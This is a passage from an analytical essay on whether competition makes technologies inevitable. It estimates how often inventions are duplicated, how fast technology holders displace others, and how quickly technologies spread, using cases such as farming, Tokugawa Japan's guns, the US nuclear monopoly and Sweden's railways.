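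The agents in this model are neither greedy nor afraid of one another, so premise 2 could still be true if well-meaning builders replaced ambitious ones. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the physicist Joseph Rotblat may have been a real example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in his colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

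Agents who know about the curse can correct for it. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. So *p* should fall as *n* rises, which would partly offset the effect of having more actors. In practice *p* may not fall, because an actor who thinks others will go ahead anyway may become less cautious.

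An agreement to hold back is also more likely to fail when more states have to ratify it. If five states must all ratify a treaty and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 41%.

### How often inventors duplicate one another

If several people are usually close to making the same invention, *n* is large and losing any one of them changes little. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples. According to Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010), the psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several similar ones and reached 1,546 cases.

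Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's conclusion that multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science and that single discoveries need special explanation. A list of duplicate discoveries cannot establish this. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, such lists prove only that duplication is possible, because their compilers did not count the discoveries that one person made alone. Several later studies did count them.

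| Count | How the sample was drawn | How much duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Ogburn and Thomas | Duplicates they found in histories of science and technology | Nearly 150 cases, no rate |
| Merton | Known duplicates | 261 cases, no rate |
| Potter | About 190 major inventions of 1800–1970, from a Wikipedia timeline | 55% had a second serious attempt or workable description; 38% had a second success or near-success |
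| Hagstrom, in Clancy | A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% of research projects |
| Hill and Stein, in Clancy | Nearly all work on protein structures, 1999–2017, from a shared database | 2.9% of proteins |
| Ganguli and colleagues, in Clancy | US patent disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014, compared with all patents | About 0.02% of patents |

Potter's 38% is higher than the 2.9% for proteins because Potter's sample contains only inventions famous enough for the timeline, and important problems attract more people. Among proteins, the most popular group received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Potter's rate fluctuated from decade to decade but showed no clear trend between 1800 and 1970, although second successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century. The rate also differed little between kinds of invention, so it doesn't seem to come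 from one unusual field.

Potter's count has weaknesses too. He had to make many judgement calls about whether two inventors worked independently, which is often hard to tell. Thomas Hancock, for instance, seems to have started on vulcanised rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But every count of this kind also misses some duplicates, because people usually stop working on a problem when they hear that somebody else has solved it.

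Clancy also estimates how long an idea would be delayed if its original discoverer gave up, using the at-least-one formula with years in place of actors. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, the figure he picks to represent an important idea, that chance falls to 12%. He concludes that redundancy is high for ideas people can see will matter and low for other ideas.

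This supports the race argument in the cases where people most often make it, which involve technologies whose value many actors already recognise. It gives the argument less support when a technology's importance becomes clear only in hindsight.

### Societies that developed apart

Separate civilisations offer another test, because they could not copy each other. Besides the Aztecs and the Spanish, Barnett and colleagues point to writing, which appeared on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. They chose these examples because the civilisations developed similar things, and they do not count the cases where civilisations differed.

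In *No True Scotland*, an essay on technological contingency, Maas argues that cases such as Cahokia and the Indus Valley deserve some weight. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex, dominant and hierarchical society without writing. The cities of the Indus Valley had a script, trade and monuments, but were much more egalitarian than the earliest states of their time. People often dismiss such examples by saying that these societies were not real technological civilisations. Maas replies that if we define a civilisation as a society with writing, monuments and standing armies, it is circular to claim that all civilisations developed them.

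The surviving evidence also overrepresents societies that built in stone, because stone lasts longer than wood. Those societies may look more alike than ancient societies in general did. In the second century, for example, builders near modern Peshawar put up wooden towers that may have been 400 to 700 feet tall, taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning eventually burned them down. However, Maas chose his examples too, so they establish that divergence happened but not how common it was.

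Wars have cut modern scientists off from each other's work. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles grew less alike each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated scientists for longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

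Neither separation was complete, and the topics of papers are a loose guide to what people can build. Still, scientists who shared textbooks and had similar instruments began to diverge in what they studied within a few years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that societies will develop roughly the same things in roughly the same order, though they might still converge on the few things that everyone badly wants.

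### Inventions that came late, or never

In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed bacteria on one of his culture plates in London. He published the finding the next year, but neither he nor the chemists who followed could purify the active substance, penicillin, and they moved on to other work. Serious development began only in 1939, when Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up at Oxford. Within about a year they had cured infected mice, and by 1944 American factories were mass-producing the drug for the Allied armies.

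Nobody held penicillin back on purpose during those eleven years. Infected wounds had killed huge numbers of soldiers in the First World War, so any army would have gained from a cure, and anyone could read Fleming's paper. But no one who could have developed the drug believed that this mould was worth years of effort. Many doctors doubted that any drug could kill bacteria inside the body without harming the patient. Part of the delay may have been technical, since chemists had better ways of drying unstable substances by 1939. The Oxford team grew the mould in bedpans, though, so a lack of expensive equipment can't have been the main obstacle.

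Penicillin also shows that a usable technology can come years after the discovery behind it. Counts of multiple discovery mostly cover discoveries, while the race argument is about usable technologies.

Other inventions seem to have arrived long after they became possible. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* mentions the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine, but cautions that a delay needs explaining only if it was abnormally long. Barnett and colleagues give an example of a short lag. They infer from the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. Single cases like these show that a lag can be short or long, but not which is normal.

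To find out what is normal, one would need a sample of everything that was feasible at some date, including what nobody built. All the counts in the table start from discoveries that somebody made, so they omit what nobody built. The bicycle's delay can be measured because somebody eventually built one, but a machine that nobody ever thought of leaves no record. Maas has tried to fill part of the gap with a list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says that many need much more analysis.

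Multiple discovery therefore supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. If Alexander Graham Bell had given up on the telephone, Elisha Gray would probably have produced one, so the telephone did not depend on Bell. But Bell and Gray filed their papers at the same patent office, under the same government, so a law against telephones would have applied to both of them even though they worked separately.

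To judge whether societies could have declined an invention, it makes more sense to count the authorities that could have stopped it than the inventors. According to a history quoted by Potter, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel independently, so stopping it would have taken four governments. Nobody knows how hard that would have been, because as far as the record goes, none of the four wanted to try.

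## Estimating the advantage and how fast possessors would replace the rest

Once somebody has built a technology, we can estimate how large a relative advantage it gives (premise 3) and how fast its possessors would replace everyone else (premise 4). A simple model connects the two.

### A model of replacement

Let P be the combined size of the possessors and N that of the non-possessors, in whatever they compete for, such as output, people or land. Suppose the possessors grow faster by s a year, so that s is 2% if they grow at 3% and everyone else grows at 1%. Over t years the ratio P/N rises by a factor of e^(st). The possessors' share of the total is x = P/(P + N), and it changes at the rate

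dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x)

The possessors' share x rises slowly near 0, because there are few possessors to grow, and near 1, because few non-possessors are left. For the share to rise from 1% to 50%, the ratio of possessors to non-possessors must rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/s years, or about 4.6/s.

| Growth advantage s | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 25% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 1,100 |
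| 1% | 460 | 110 |
| 2% | 230 | 55 |
| 5% | 92 | 22 |
| 20% | 23 | 5.5 |

At s = 2%, possessors who start with 1% of the total have only about 7% after a century, so people living through the early part of a replacement could easily miss it. A possessor that is already large, as a great power might be, reaches half in about a quarter of the time (last column).

The table assumes that the advantage lasts, but for many technologies it doesn't. If a machine cuts costs by 30% in an industry that makes up 5% of the economy, the country that has it gets a one-time gain of about 1.5% in output. If that gain arrives over ten years, s is 0.15% for those years and zero afterwards. A country that started with the same output as its rival ends up with 50.4% of their combined output. Possessors replace the rest only if the technology keeps raising their growth, raises their level of output enormously,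 or lets them take what others have.

How much an actor's share grows depends on its growth advantage s multiplied by the number of years the advantage lasts, so both need to be estimated. An actor with 10% of the total that outgrows the others by 20% a year for four years finishes with almost 20%, but if the others catch up after one year, it finishes with 12%.

The cost of the technology also belongs in s. According to the historian Clifford Rogers, a knight's equipment cost about £32 in the mid-thirteenth century, while a well-equipped bowman of the early fifteenth century needed only £1 6s 8d. A ruler could equip about two dozen bowmen for the price of equipping one knight, which probably mattered as much as how effective each arrow was. Cost worked against the Republic of Siena, which in 1553 began building the new kind of fortification that could withstand cannon. According to the historian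 Geoffrey Parker, it spent so much on the walls that it could not pay for a relief army when its enemies invaded the next year. The walls were only half finished. Siena surrendered, and Florence eventually annexed it.

The model fits war less well than growth, because conquest happens in occasional large steps. A small edge in weapons may change nothing for decades and then decide a battle in which one side loses everything. For war, s is at best an average over many such contests, and it is of little use for predicting any one of them.

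### Adding imitation

In the basic model, a non-possessor remains one until it has shrunk to nothing. Real societies copy. Suppose that in any year a non-possessor adopts the technology with probability m·x, so that copying becomes more likely as more of its neighbours have something to copy. The share then changes at the rate

dx/dt = (s + m)·x·(1 − x)

If s is zero and m is 20%, the practice still goes from 1% to 50% in 23 years, even though no group has grown faster than another. A growth advantage of 20% would produce the same curve, so we cannot tell from a graph of adoption whether the holdouts died out or took up the practice.

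The difference shows up in what happens to the first builders. If y is the share of the total that belongs to them and their descendants, the same assumptions give

y = y₀·(x/x₀)^(s/(s + m))

where y₀ and x₀ are the shares at the start. Take s = 2%, m = 8% and a start at 1%. The practice reaches half of the total in 46 years and eventually all of it, but the first builders end with about 2.5%. Without imitation they would have ended with everything. So quick copying makes the conclusion that everyone will have the technology more likely to be true, while taking away much of what the first builder hoped to win.

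### Farming

The oldest large case is farming. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that farming was impossible in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, which ended about 11,600 years ago, and mandatory in the Holocene, the epoch since. During the last ice age the climate swung sharply within decades, much of the land was dry, and the air had too little carbon dioxide for plants to grow well. People with modern abilities lived under those conditions for some 30,000 years without taking up farming. Premise 1 of the race argument was false then, so rivalry could not have led to farming, however strong it was.

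Richerson and colleagues argue that farming became compulsory in the long run once the climate stabilised. A hectare of crops feeds more people than a hectare of forest, so farming groups grew and put pressure on neighbouring foragers. They could buy the foragers' land, persuade them to farm, or drive them off. They could also compete without hostility by hunting the game the foragers depended on.

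Their evidence is that people on different continents took up farming independently, about ten times in all, and that it spread from those centres to nearly all the land that suited it. Farmers rarely went back to foraging. In southern Sweden they did for about 600 years, and Polynesians who settled the uninhabited islands of Hawaii and New Zealand lived largely by foraging for a few centuries, until their numbers built up. The Polynesian case fits the theory well, because the settlers had nobody to compete with.

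"In the long run" can mean thousands of years here. Farming took about 4,000 years to spread from the Near East to Europe's Atlantic coast. In Japan, the Jomon people lived in settled villages and ate large amounts of plant food by 11,000 years ago, but serious agriculture began only when rice arrived from the mainland about 2,500 years ago. Maize never spread from the American Southwest into California, though the Southwest's irrigation methods would have worked there with modest changes. Californians and Australians were still foraging when Europeans arrived.

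Population growth cannot account for delays this long. Richerson and colleagues use the replacement model's equation to calculate that a population growing at up to 1% a year would go from 1% to 99% of what its land can support in about 920 years. They conclude that the slow step was working out new crops, diets and social rules. A forecaster in the Near East 9,000 years ago who expected farming to take over would have been right about most of the world, but farming did not take over in California for another 8,500 years.

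Ancient DNA partly answers whether foragers became farmers or farmers replaced them. Penn State's *Ancient DNA reveals farming spread through migration* describes models of movement, growth and learning, fitted to the speed of farming's advance and the ancestry of 618 Europeans of the period. It reports that foragers mostly kept foraging while farming communities expanded around them, and that copying hardly sped up the advance. In a talk on the same question, Fort (2024) estimates that about 0.1% of farmers each year converted a forager or had children with one. In the model above, if farmers started as 1% of the population and outgrew foragers by 1% a year, an imitation rate of 0.1% would leave the first farmers' descendants with about two thirds of the final population.

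Those figures are rough. Fort estimates from genetic data that cultural transmission accounts for between 2% and 24% of the spread, and archaeological data alone allow anything from 0% to 48%. The share also varied by region. *Out-of-Anatolia* (2025) finds from 30 newly sequenced genomes that local foragers in West Anatolia took up farming practices, alongside migrants from the east. Their mixed descendants then carried farming into southeastern Europe.

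The replacement also seems to have involved little direct struggle, so greater numbers alone can substantially change a group's share of the population. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) simulated the spread and compared it with the genomes of 67 prehistoric people. The researchers infer that farmers had about five times the foragers' effective population, a measure based on genetic diversity, and that competition between the two groups was limited. Farmers and foragers also mixed more over time.

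Farming does not appear to have made people better off. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, an economics paper that traces farming's invention to seasonal climates, takes it as established that people consumed less per head after they adopted farming. This is close to a pure case of relative advantage without absolute gain, but the paper's explanation complicates it. People who stored food may have eaten less on average but gone hungry less often in the lean season, which would have given them a reason to settle down and farm regardless of what their neighbours did.

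### War among villages and empires

Farming replaced foraging mainly because farming populations grew faster. To estimate how fast war replaces some groups with others, the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied ethnographers' records of fighting in New Guinea before colonial governments suppressed it. Their 1995 paper estimated that about 2% to 31% of groups disappeared each generation, depending on the region. Few of these groups were killed off entirely, and the survivors usually scattered and joined relatives or allies elsewhere.

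Even at these rates, replacement is slow. Suppose that 10% of groups vanish every 25 years, that all the groups that vanish lack some useful practice, and that groups with the practice take over their land. Then s is about 0.4%, and the practice needs roughly 1,100 years to go from 1% to 50%. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. That is fast enough to matter over the history of farming societies, but far too slow to explain a change within a few generations. When a technology does spread within a lifetime, imitation or foresight is probably the main cause.

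Peter Turchin and colleagues ran a larger-scale test of the effect of war in 2013. They divided a map of Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres across and simulated the years from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In the simulation, communities fight their neighbours, and winners annex losers. The institutions that hold a large state together take resources to maintain, so they tend to decay unless wars keep eliminating the states that lack them. Horse-based weapons, first chariots and later cavalry, start at the edge of the steppe and make war more intense wherever they spread. The simulation accounted for about 65% of the variation in where and when large states actually appeared, and it did much worse without the spread of weapons from the steppe.

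The fit is striking for so simple a simulation, and it supports Dafoe's claim that competition leaves a pattern visible only from a distance. It shows that war could have produced the pattern. But other things, including trade and disease, also followed the steppe frontier, and a simulation that omits them can't rule them out as causes.

War also seems to favour different kinds of states in different conditions. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that competition produces large, loosely run empires where societies are thinly spread, and large, centralised states in dense systems. The article also disputes the sociologist Charles Tilly's popular argument that heavy taxation arose because rulers had to pay for wars. It argues that rulers want as much revenue as possible whether or not they face an enemy. If so, the growth of tax offices is weaker evidence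 of military competition than it looks.

### Japan and the gun

Japan shows what happens when the competition stops and then returns. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Tanegashima in 1543, during a long civil war between regional lords, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. At the battle of Nagashino in 1575, the warlord Oda Nobunaga put gunners behind wooden palisades and broke the attack of the Takeda clan, which was famous for its cavalry. (The traditional figure is 3,000 gunners, which some historians think is too high.) Within one lifetime of the guns' arrival, lords needed them to have any hope of winning.

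Then the war ended. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main opponents in 1600 and became shogun, the country's military ruler, in 1603. In 1615 the Tokugawa destroyed their last serious rivals, at Osaka. The shogunate limited each domain to one castle, later made the lords spend alternate years in the capital, and brought leading gunsmiths under its supervision. In the 1630s it restricted foreign trade to a few closely watched channels and expelled the Portuguese. After it put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan fought no major war for more than two hundred years. Its soldiers kept their matchlocks while European armies adopted flintlocks and then rifles.

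The best-known account of this period is Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese deliberately turned back from firearms to the sword, partly because guns let a peasant kill a samurai, swords had great symbolic value, and the islands were hard to invade. He had nuclear weapons in mind and offered Japan as proof that a society can give up an advanced weapon and still flourish.

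Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. David Howell, in a 2009 article on firearms under the Tokugawa, described a countryside full of guns. Farmers used them against boar, deer and other animals that ate the crops, and in some domains villagers may have had more guns than the samurai did. Officials registered and regulated these guns but did not try to get rid of them. Domains kept firearms in their armouries, and schools of gunnery went on teaching. On this view, Japan kept its guns but stopped using them in war because the wars had ended, and it had little reason to pay for better ones.

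Howell's version is more convincing, and it makes the case less useful to both sides. Japan can't serve as an example of a nation renouncing a weapon. But anyone who thinks that possessors always displace non-possessors has to explain how Japan's armies fell further and further behind Europe's for two centuries without Japan losing anything by it. The Tokugawa kept order among the lords, much as Schmookler thought a higher authority would have to, and the sea kept everyone else out. Together these kept s close to zero, so old weapons could stay in use indefinitely.

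Distance gradually stopped protecting Japan in the nineteenth century. In 1808 a British warship entered Nagasaki harbour and forced the authorities to hand over supplies. News of China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese officials and scholars, and some Japanese began preparing before anyone had attacked them. By the early 1850s the domain of Saga had built a furnace to cast iron cannon on the European model.

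Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and a letter demanding that the country open its ports. He returned in February 1854 with a larger squadron. The shogunate knew its coastal guns could not stop him, and it signed a treaty in March. Further treaties in 1858 limited Japan's control over its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts.

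The domains of Satsuma and Choshu tried to resist. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital, Kagoshima, in 1863, and a fleet from four Western countries destroyed Choshu's batteries at Shimonoseki the next year. Both domains then bought modern rifles and ships, joined forces, and overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The new government, ruling in the name of the Meiji emperor, abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873, and ended the samurai's stipends in 1876. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, an army made up largely of conscripts beat them. By 1905 Japan had defeated China and Russia.

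So the replacement that premise 4 predicts came, mostly by imitation. Japan survived as a country but lost the shogunate and the samurai order. Once foreign warships could reach Japan at will, the change took about 25 years, after more than 200 in which very little had happened. A forecast based only on how much better European guns were would have been wrong about the first two centuries, because the guns gave no advantage over Japan until somebody was both able and willing to bring them there.

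Korea had no comparable army, and Japan annexed it in 1910.

### Conquest since 1945

Korea was one of many states that disappeared. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 ceased to exist, 50 of them violently. Up to 1945, a state disappeared about once every three years. Since then, violent state death has almost stopped. South Vietnam fell in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition restored Kuwait within months.

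Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States especially promoted and sometimes enforced. Nuclear deterrence, alliances and the falling value of land probably also helped, and their effects are hard to separate. Whatever the cause, a state that falls behind in military technology today is much less likely to disappear than Korea was. Most estimates of s can therefore leave out conquest, the fastest form of replacement.

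But the risk remains. Dan Altman, another political scientist, showed in 2020 that attempts to seize whole countries had become rare while attempts to seize small pieces of territory continued. Russia attempted something much bigger when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It failed to take Kyiv, but that September it declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, none of which it fully controlled. In 2023 Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenians had governed for three decades as a republic that no UN member recognised. Azerbaijan's drones had given it a large advantage over Armenian forces in the war of 2020.

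Fazal warned in 2022 that the norm against conquest might not survive if Russia's invasion of Ukraine succeeded. Two cases are too few to tell whether the rate of state death has changed, and the larger victim survived. Still, they show that a forecast shouldn't treat the end of conquest as permanent. If the norm depends on powerful states to enforce it, the forecast also depends on whether those states remain willing to do so.

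### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the most powerful weapons yet made, from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This large military advantage was not enough for it to replace its rivals. During those years, the Soviet Union consolidated its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and kept the largest army on the continent, and the communists won the civil war in China.

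Part of the explanation is that the advantage was smaller than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, few aircraft able to deliver them, and poor maps of Soviet targets. American planners doubted that such an arsenal could stop a Soviet advance into western Europe. The monopoly lasted only four years, and it ended before the stockpile was big enough to change that.

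The United States also did not want to replace anyone by force. A few people proposed using the monopoly while it lasted. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. President Truman's government rejected preventive war, and from 1948 it spent about $13 billion on rebuilding western Europe, where no country had the bomb. America's share of world output fell as the others recovered. Premise 4 therefore holds only if possessors are willing to use their advantage against non-possessors, at least when the advantage is military. A more ruthless government might have behaved differently, but it would still have had only fifty bombs.

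Nuclear weapons may also do little to help a state take things from others. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to give something up, and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than other states. The weapons are better at deterring attack. A technology that only protects its possessor slows replacement, because it preserves states that would otherwise have lost.

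### Pressure that stops short of conquest

Governments worry about falling behind even when nobody is likely to conquer them. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether this worry makes countries adopt technologies faster. They tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each year, they measured how concentrated power was among states, using an index of population, military strength, steel production and energy use. They theorize that leaders usually give in to industries that would lose from a new technology, but resist them when the world looks more dangerous. It should look more dangerous when power is spread more evenly.

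Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in concentration was associated with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use per person from 4.26% to 5.6%, which shortens the doubling time from about 17 years to about 13. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. The relationship became about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

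Sweden's railways illustrate this mechanism. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament refused to pay for railways. Large landowners disliked the idea, some opponents said trains would spread cholera, and private schemes in the 1840s came to nothing. People already knew that railways could move troops. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and although nobody had attacked Sweden, the parliament that met in November soon agreed to large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s they took almost 15% of government revenue.

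There is only one international system, so the 188 years studied are not 188 independent trials, and much else changed between 1820 and 2008. Average levels of democracy rose, for instance, and controlling for them reduces the estimated effect of concentration by about a third. Milner and Solstad also mention another way that concentration could affect adoption. When many states are powerful, they find it harder to agree to keep a technology to themselves, so a country that wants one can more easily find a seller. The study also covers adoption, mostly of technologies from abroad, rather than invention. It is decent evidence that rivalry speeds up the spread of a technology that already exists. The size of the effect, about a third, suggests that most adoption would still have happened with less rivalry, only later.

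Competition may change how states are organised even when it no longer destroys them. *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), examines how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. Meiji Japan is an example of such change, since it abolished its feudal domains and introduced conscription. If a new technology favoured states that were organised differently, the old kind of state could disappear without any border moving. Anyone who applies premise 4 to a technology therefore has to say whether it would replace a country, a government, a class of people or a way of running things.

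Economic growth can shift shares substantially in peacetime too. By the International Monetary Fund's estimates, adjusted for differences in prices, China's share of world output rose from a little over 2% in 1980 to about 19% in the early 2020s. In the replacement model, that rise requires an s of about 5% sustained for four decades. Few large countries have come close to this, so 5% is a useful benchmark for claims about new technologies. But China's rise does not fit the race argument neatly, because China began as a non-possessor of most modern industry and gained share from the early possessors largely by adopting what others had invented.

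### Where the law decides what wins

Dafoe points out that what counts as an advantage in business depends partly on what the law allows. Armies compete under few enforced rules, but firms compete under rules about safety, pollution, patents, wages and tax, and a change in those rules can reverse the sign of s.

For example, keeping hens in small bare cages makes eggs cheaper, so in an unregulated market farms that use the cages tend to drive out those that don't. The European Union banned such cages from 2012. The cages worked as well as before, but farmers who kept them now risked prosecution, and more expensive methods took over. A forecast based only on the costs of the two methods would have been wrong about which one would prevail.

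Firms can also change the law by lobbying, and a technology that makes its owners rich gives them money to lobby for its protection. This is one reason to estimate the advantage early, before the possessors are large enough to shape the law themselves.

Rules of this kind also apply only within a government's borders, unless it controls what crosses them. Californian voters decided in 2018 to ban the sale of eggs and pork from animals kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was, and the US Supreme Court let the pork rules stand in 2023. A farmer in Iowa who wants Californian customers has to follow California's standard. This method works only when the foreign party needs access to the market, so it offers no protection against an invading army.

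## Estimating how the technology would spread

An actor that has the technology keeps its growth advantage only until its rivals get the technology too. The replacement model represented how quickly that happens with a single number, the yearly rate of imitation. For a real technology, that rate depends on how the technology could reach rivals and what would slow its spread.

### Routes and obstacles

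The simplest way for a technology to spread is by purchase. A buyer gets a working machine without having to learn how to make one, but depends on the seller for parts. Before the First World War, Russia had no leading electrical company and imported its transformers and measuring instruments. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) recounts that when the war cut off these imports, Russian industry could not make the equipment itself. A forecast should therefore distinguish between countries that could use a technology and countries that could make it.

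Countries that can't buy a technology can try to copy or steal it. In the eighteenth century the French government employed John Holker, who was born near Manchester. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he obtained samples and tools from English industries and persuaded experienced workers to move to France. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) describes how other states, from the early American republic to Meiji Japan, smuggled blueprints and machines, hired British engineers and subsidised firms that adopted British technology.

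They wanted the engineers as well as the blueprints because buying machinery or learning a design was often not enough, as *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* (Grace's Guide) explains. Much of the skill was tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Even the country that developed a technology can lose this knowledge. When the United States needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, it had few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) reports that making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. Another country that stole the same records would presumably have found it no easier.

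A country that steals a design may also lack the tools to build it. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to produce them. In the early 1980s it bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls. Blocking either the espionage or the purchase might have been enough to keep the Soviet Union from making the propellers.

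Independent invention is the only way a technology can spread that secrecy can't prevent. Barnett and colleagues mention that Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, about a month apart. Neither country could have kept the jet engine from the other by hiding its own work.

### Why a long lead and a quick spread conflict

People who make the race argument often claim both that the first builder will gain a great deal and that everyone will soon have the technology. These claims are hard to reconcile because fast copying, as the imitation model showed, takes away much of the first builder's reward. If copying is slow enough to preserve the reward, some of the others may never get the technology.

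Suppose two rivals start out the same size, and a new technology lets whichever has it grow 10% a year faster. One rival gets the technology first, and the other gets it *t* years later. By then the leader is e^(0.1t) times as large as its rival, and that ratio stays constant because both now grow at the same rate.

| Lead in years | Leader's size relative to its rival | Leader's share of the two | Development cost that would cancel the gain |
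|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 55% | 18% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 62% | 39% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 73% | 63% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 88% | 86% |

The last column gives the cost as a share of the leader's starting size and assumes that the rival copies for free. With a 10% advantage and a two-year lead, a leader that spent a fifth of what it had on development would end up slightly smaller than the rival that waited. A 10% advantage is very large, about twice what China's rise required. At 1%, a two-year lead makes the leader only 2% larger.

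When copying is quick and cheap, each actor may prefer to let someone else go first. Patents are meant to solve this problem in business. A government gives the inventor exclusive rights, usually for about twenty years, in return for publishing the design. States have no such arrangement for weapons, so a state that wants a lead has to rely on secrecy or on the weapon being hard to copy.

Even when a technology can be copied quickly, actors have a strong reason to adopt it. An actor that refused it for twenty years would face rivals 7.4 times its size, no matter which of them had it first. But an actor that adopted it soon after the leader would do almost as well as the leader, so this is only a reason to avoid being last. It gives more support to the claim that a technology will spread once somebody has it than to the claim that somebody will pay to develop it.

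The conflict also eases if copying is fast among a few capable rivals and slow everywhere else. Two great powers might match each other within three years while both stay decades ahead of smaller countries. They would then gain a large advantage over everyone else but little over each other. A worldwide average speed of diffusion would hide this difference.

The spread of a technology can also change what it is good for, so an army that plans on keeping an early advantage may be wrong. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, gives the example of the machine gun in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. It helped attackers when only one side had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it contributed to the trench stalemate of the First World War.

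### How long countries have taken

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

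| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines (spindles) | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar cells | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These lags are measured from the date of invention, so they differ from a leader's head start over its rivals. Solar cells were too expensive for ordinary power generation anywhere for decades after 1954, so for most of those 56 years no country was catching up with a leader. The average also includes poor countries that were not rivals of the inventor. In a race between leading powers, the lag is probably much shorter.

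The sample is also biased towards success, because Fink and colleagues concentrated on major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. This leaves out technologies that never spread beyond a few users. Within the sample, differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries. A forecaster would therefore learn more from the history of similar technologies than from a country's general record.

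Adoption depends on how much a country uses a technology as well as when the technology arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries have become more alike in when they get a technology but less alike in how much they use it. In Fink and colleagues' data, developing countries use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced economies. The figure for 4G mobile networks is 135%, but it is based on how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

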